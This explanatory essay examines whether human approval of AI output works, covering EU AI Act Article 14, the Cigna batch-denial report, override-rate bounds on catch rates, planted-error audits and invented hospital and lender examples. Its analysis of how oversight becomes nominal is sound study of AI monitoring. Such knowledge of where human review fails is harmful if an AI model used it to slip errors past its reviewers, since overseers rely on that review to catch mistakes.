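The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

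In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, even doctors trained in AI did worse with flawed recommendations than with unaltered ones, so awareness may not protect reviewers much.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who compare the same blurred images may still make the same mistake, as with double reading of mammograms.

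Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, this was partly because the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

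The rules will not apply to systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But high-risk AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a flawed system that the public might otherwise have rejected, and front-line staff may take the blame when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

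A duty to review can be useful even when reviewers catch few errors, because it makes someone responsible for the decision and gives the person affected someone to challenge. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) adds that people choose more carefully when they expect to answer for their choices.

But this argument supports having a responsible person more than having that person approve every item. Ghanem concludes that people are needed to decide what a system should do, answer for it and be able to stop it, and that none of these roles requires approving individual actions.

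An appeal differs from routine approval because someone contesting a refusal can supply missing facts and point to the supposed error, so the second reviewer has more context and knows where to look. But appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal or who give up, and they come too late for a patient who has already taken ibuprofen on mistaken advice.

Green's objection therefore has most force against a step that leaves reviewers with the blame but without the means to catch errors.

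### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. Its PxDx software checked whether the company accepted the tests and treatments on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor said that signing 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

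At that rate, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it helped pay claims for common, low-cost tests and treatments faster. It also said nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment.

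Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, the time figures mean that the doctors can't have read the patient's file in more than a tiny share of cases, so they had almost no chance of noticing a patient whose history justified an unusual test. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong, and many of the claims may have fallen outside what Cigna covered.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that the company had let software make a decision that their insurance plans reserved for a doctor. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the doctors' review was adequate.

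### The limit that an override rate sets

Most organisations can count how often reviewers reject or change what the AI prepared. If an organisation also knows how often the AI is wrong, it can calculate the largest share of errors its reviewers could be catching.

Suppose the AI prepares *N* items. A share *e* of them contain an error, and reviewers override a share *r* of them. That makes *eN* faulty items and *rN* overrides. A reviewer can't stop a faulty item without overriding it, so reviewers catch at most *rN* faulty items out of *eN*:

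catch rate ≤ *r* / *e*

If reviewers override 3% of items and 10% contain errors, they catch at most 30% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are faulty and reviewers override 30, so at least 70 faulty items get through.

The true figure is usually lower because some overrides do not correct an error. Reviewers may reject sound work or change only its style, or they may edit a faulty draft and leave the mistake in, as several physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment. If a share *p* of overrides correct a real error, then

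catch rate = *p* × *r* / *e*

If 18 of the 30 overrides corrected a real error, reviewers caught 18% of the 100 faulty items. A reviewer who picked 3% of the items at random and fixed any errors in them would catch about 3% of the faulty items.

Reviewers can't report the errors they missed, so the error rate has to be estimated independently of their decisions. One way is to have experts with full context recheck a random sample of approved items. Suppose they recheck 200 of the 970 approved items and find 17 faulty ones, which suggests about 82 faulty items among all 970. Since reviewers caught another 18, the estimated catch rate is again about 18%, although with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 26%.

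The limit is of no use when errors are rare. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and override 3%. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 30 overrides for every dangerous command, so the limit would allow any catch rate from zero to 100%. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* makes the related point that a high approval rate can result from a good model or from ceremonial review.

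Ghanem proposes treating a lack of overrides as a warning sign, since a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The sign is useful only after the reviewer has seen enough items. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 items, a reviewer who has seen 200 has probably not seen an error.

An organisation should not make the override rate a target. Reviewers who have to override 10% of items can meet the target by rewording sound drafts, which would raise the rate without catching more errors.

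### Planted errors as a measurement

Planted errors can measure the catch rate directly even when real errors are rare, but a fair number must be planted. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 50% to 94%, while catching 40 of 50 narrows the range to between 67% and 89%. The organisation also has to count how many sound items reviewers reject.

A good score may still be misleading if the planted errors are easier to notice than the ones the AI makes. Ghanem suggests checking for this with a ratio:

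*ρ* = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors from another source

If doctors miss 20% of planted errors but an audit shows that they miss 50% of the AI's own, *ρ* is 2.5. Their 80% score on the planted errors then overstates their catch rate on the AI's errors, which is 50%. A value of *ρ* near 1 would mean that the planted errors are a fair test.

Ghanem expects the ratio *ρ* to be higher when reviewers see the AI's verdict before recording their own, because they may adopt the AI's assumptions. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, describes the result that would refute it, and reports no new experiment. The ratio could also be high because the AI fails on cases that are hard for everyone.

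### Time, context and the power to refuse

An organisation can compare how long reviewers take with how long a competent review takes. At 240 words a minute, reading a 160-word draft takes 40 seconds, not counting time spent on the patient's message or record. A better standard is the time experienced people take to check a sample carefully.

Average review time can look adequate even when most drafts were skimmed. A doctor who approves 90 drafts in 5 seconds each and spends 7 minutes on each of 10 others averages 46.5 seconds per draft. Some of the quick approvals could be reasonable, such as those for replies that only confirm an appointment. Review times can show that a complex item was approved too quickly for a proper check, but they can't confirm that the other items were checked properly.

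To test whether reviewers have enough context, a few experts can search for planted errors with no time limit, using only what the reviewers see. The share they find is a good estimate of the most that any reviewer could catch from that material. If the experts find 95% of the errors and the usual reviewers find 30%, the problem is probably time, skill or attention. If the experts find only 35%, even very careful reviewers would need more information.

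The power to refuse is harder to measure, because a reviewer may formally have it and still find it too difficult to use. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, describes workplaces where sending something back causes a day's delay and approving it causes none. An organisation can compare how much time and how many steps each choice takes, and count how often managers reverse a refusal. It could also let reviewers record doubts confidentially. If they note a planted error and approve the item anyway, they saw the problem but did not feel able to stop it.

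Two papers from 2026 pair conditions for effective review with ways to check them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends tracking the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often they override or escalate safety-critical recommendations. Ghanem has a longer list, which makes up the first two columns here:

| Condition | Indicator | What a good result leaves open |
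|---|---|---|
| The reviewer could do the task unaided | Planted errors caught without AI help | Whether the reviewer does as well after seeing the AI's answer |
| There is enough time | Typical review time against the time available, and length of the queue | How the reviewer uses the time |
| The reviewer has the evidence | Gaps in the records of past decisions | Whether the reviewer reads the evidence |
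| The reviewer judges first | Share of decisions with a prior judgement on record, and rate of disagreement with the AI | Whether the reviewer then gives up correct judgements |
| The reviewer stays alert | Planted errors caught over time, and override rate against the AI's error rate | Whether the planted errors resemble real ones |
| The reviewer is independent of the team that built or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | Whether refusing is costly in practice |
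| Someone can stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills | Whether anyone would notice a reason to stop it |

Most of these indicators concern whether good review is possible. Only those based on planted errors and overrides give much evidence of how many errors reviewers stop, and Ghanem lets each organisation decide what level is acceptable. An organisation could have clear reporting lines, complete records and a well-rehearsed stop procedure while its reviewers still approved almost every error.

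### Results with and without the approval step

The most direct way to test an approval step is to compare results with and without it. For low-risk work that is easy to undo, an organisation can let a random share of items skip approval and count the errors in both groups.

For riskier work, an organization can keep a copy of each draft as the AI wrote it. Experts who don't know which version they are reading can then grade a sample of the original drafts and the versions that reviewers approved. The difference in grades shows the net effect of the review, including any errors that reviewers introduced. It doesn't show whether the AI's drafts were better or worse than what people would have written.

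Review can make results worse. TinyFish cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses occurred mainly when the AI alone was better than the person, probably because people who could not have found the better answer themselves also struggled to tell when to overrule the AI. Many of the experiments had people make decisions with AI advice instead of approving finished work, so the result is a reason to run the comparison but does not predict its outcome.

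It is unclear how many organisations have compared outcomes with and without human verification. TinyFish says that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied on human verification and that none made this comparison. The 74% comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build agents. The survey received 306 responses, and the researchers kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those 86 answered the question about evaluation methods, so the 74% represents 23 systems. Even with a random sample, 31 answers would leave a plausible range of 57% to 86%, and this sample was not random, because the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks.

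The question also covered more than approval steps. Respondents could choose several methods, and human verification included any check by experts, operators or users that outputs were correct. Pan and colleagues do not report in their main results whether anyone compared outcomes with and without human review, so TinyFish's second claim needs another source.

Such comparisons may be rare because most of the agents discussed in the researchers' 20 interviews worked on tasks with no quick way to tell whether an output was right. One team, whose agents help obtain insurance approval for treatment, learned about errors only later, from financial losses or delays for patients. But some teams already collected part of the necessary data. An AI model scored each output, and experts checked those with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample can reveal errors in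 outputs that would otherwise have gone unchecked.

A comparison could also include a third option, in which people check a random sample of the work afterwards instead of approving everything in advance. Ghanem predicts that this would catch more errors when volumes are high, if the AI can take only limited and reversible actions. Sampling would be a poor substitute for approval where an error does permanent harm.

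### Two invented workflows

Suppose a hospital uses AI to prepare medication lists for patients going home, and a pharmacist approves each one. Experts who check a sample of the AI's drafts against the full records find errors in 8% of them. The pharmacists change 12% of the lists, so the override limit is above 100% and gives no information about how many errors they catch.

The other tests are more informative. Over several months, the hospital plants 60 errors, half of them omissions, and the pharmacists catch 46 (77%). Experts with unlimited time find 57 of them using the same screen, which shows the patient's earlier prescriptions beside the draft. The pharmacists typically spend three minutes on a list, about as long as a careful check takes. They can return a list to the ward with one click, and doing so doesn't count against their workload targets.

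Finally, experts grade 200 lists before and after review without knowing which is which. They find 16 faulty lists before review and 5 afterwards. The pharmacists corrected 12 and introduced one new error. This approval is substantive, although the hospital might still ask why the pharmacists missed 14 of the planted errors.

Suppose a lender's AI recommends refusing 2,000 loan applications a month, and an employee confirms or overrides each refusal. Senior staff re-examine a random sample of the recommendations with the full files and find that 8% are wrong, which suggests about 160 a month. Employees override 1%, or 20 a month, so their catch rate, the share of wrong refusals they correct, can't exceed about 12.5%. Only 12 of the 20 overrides correct a wrong refusal, so the actual catch rate is about 7.5%. The other 8 grant loans that the lender should have refused.

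Employees typically spend nine seconds on an application that takes six minutes to read properly. Their screen shows the AI's score and a one-line reason, but the applicant's bank statements are in another system. They can confirm a refusal with one click, but overriding it requires a written explanation and a manager's signature.

The review reduces the lender's wrong decisions on these applications from 160 a month to 156. The approval is nominal, even though an employee's name is on every refusal. In the EU, the lender might also struggle to argue that its employees make these decisions, since they follow the AI 99% of the time.

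Telling the employees to slow down would not solve the problem, because the score doesn't show what is in the bank statements. Putting the statements on the screen might not be enough either if employees still have nine seconds and need a manager's signature to disagree.
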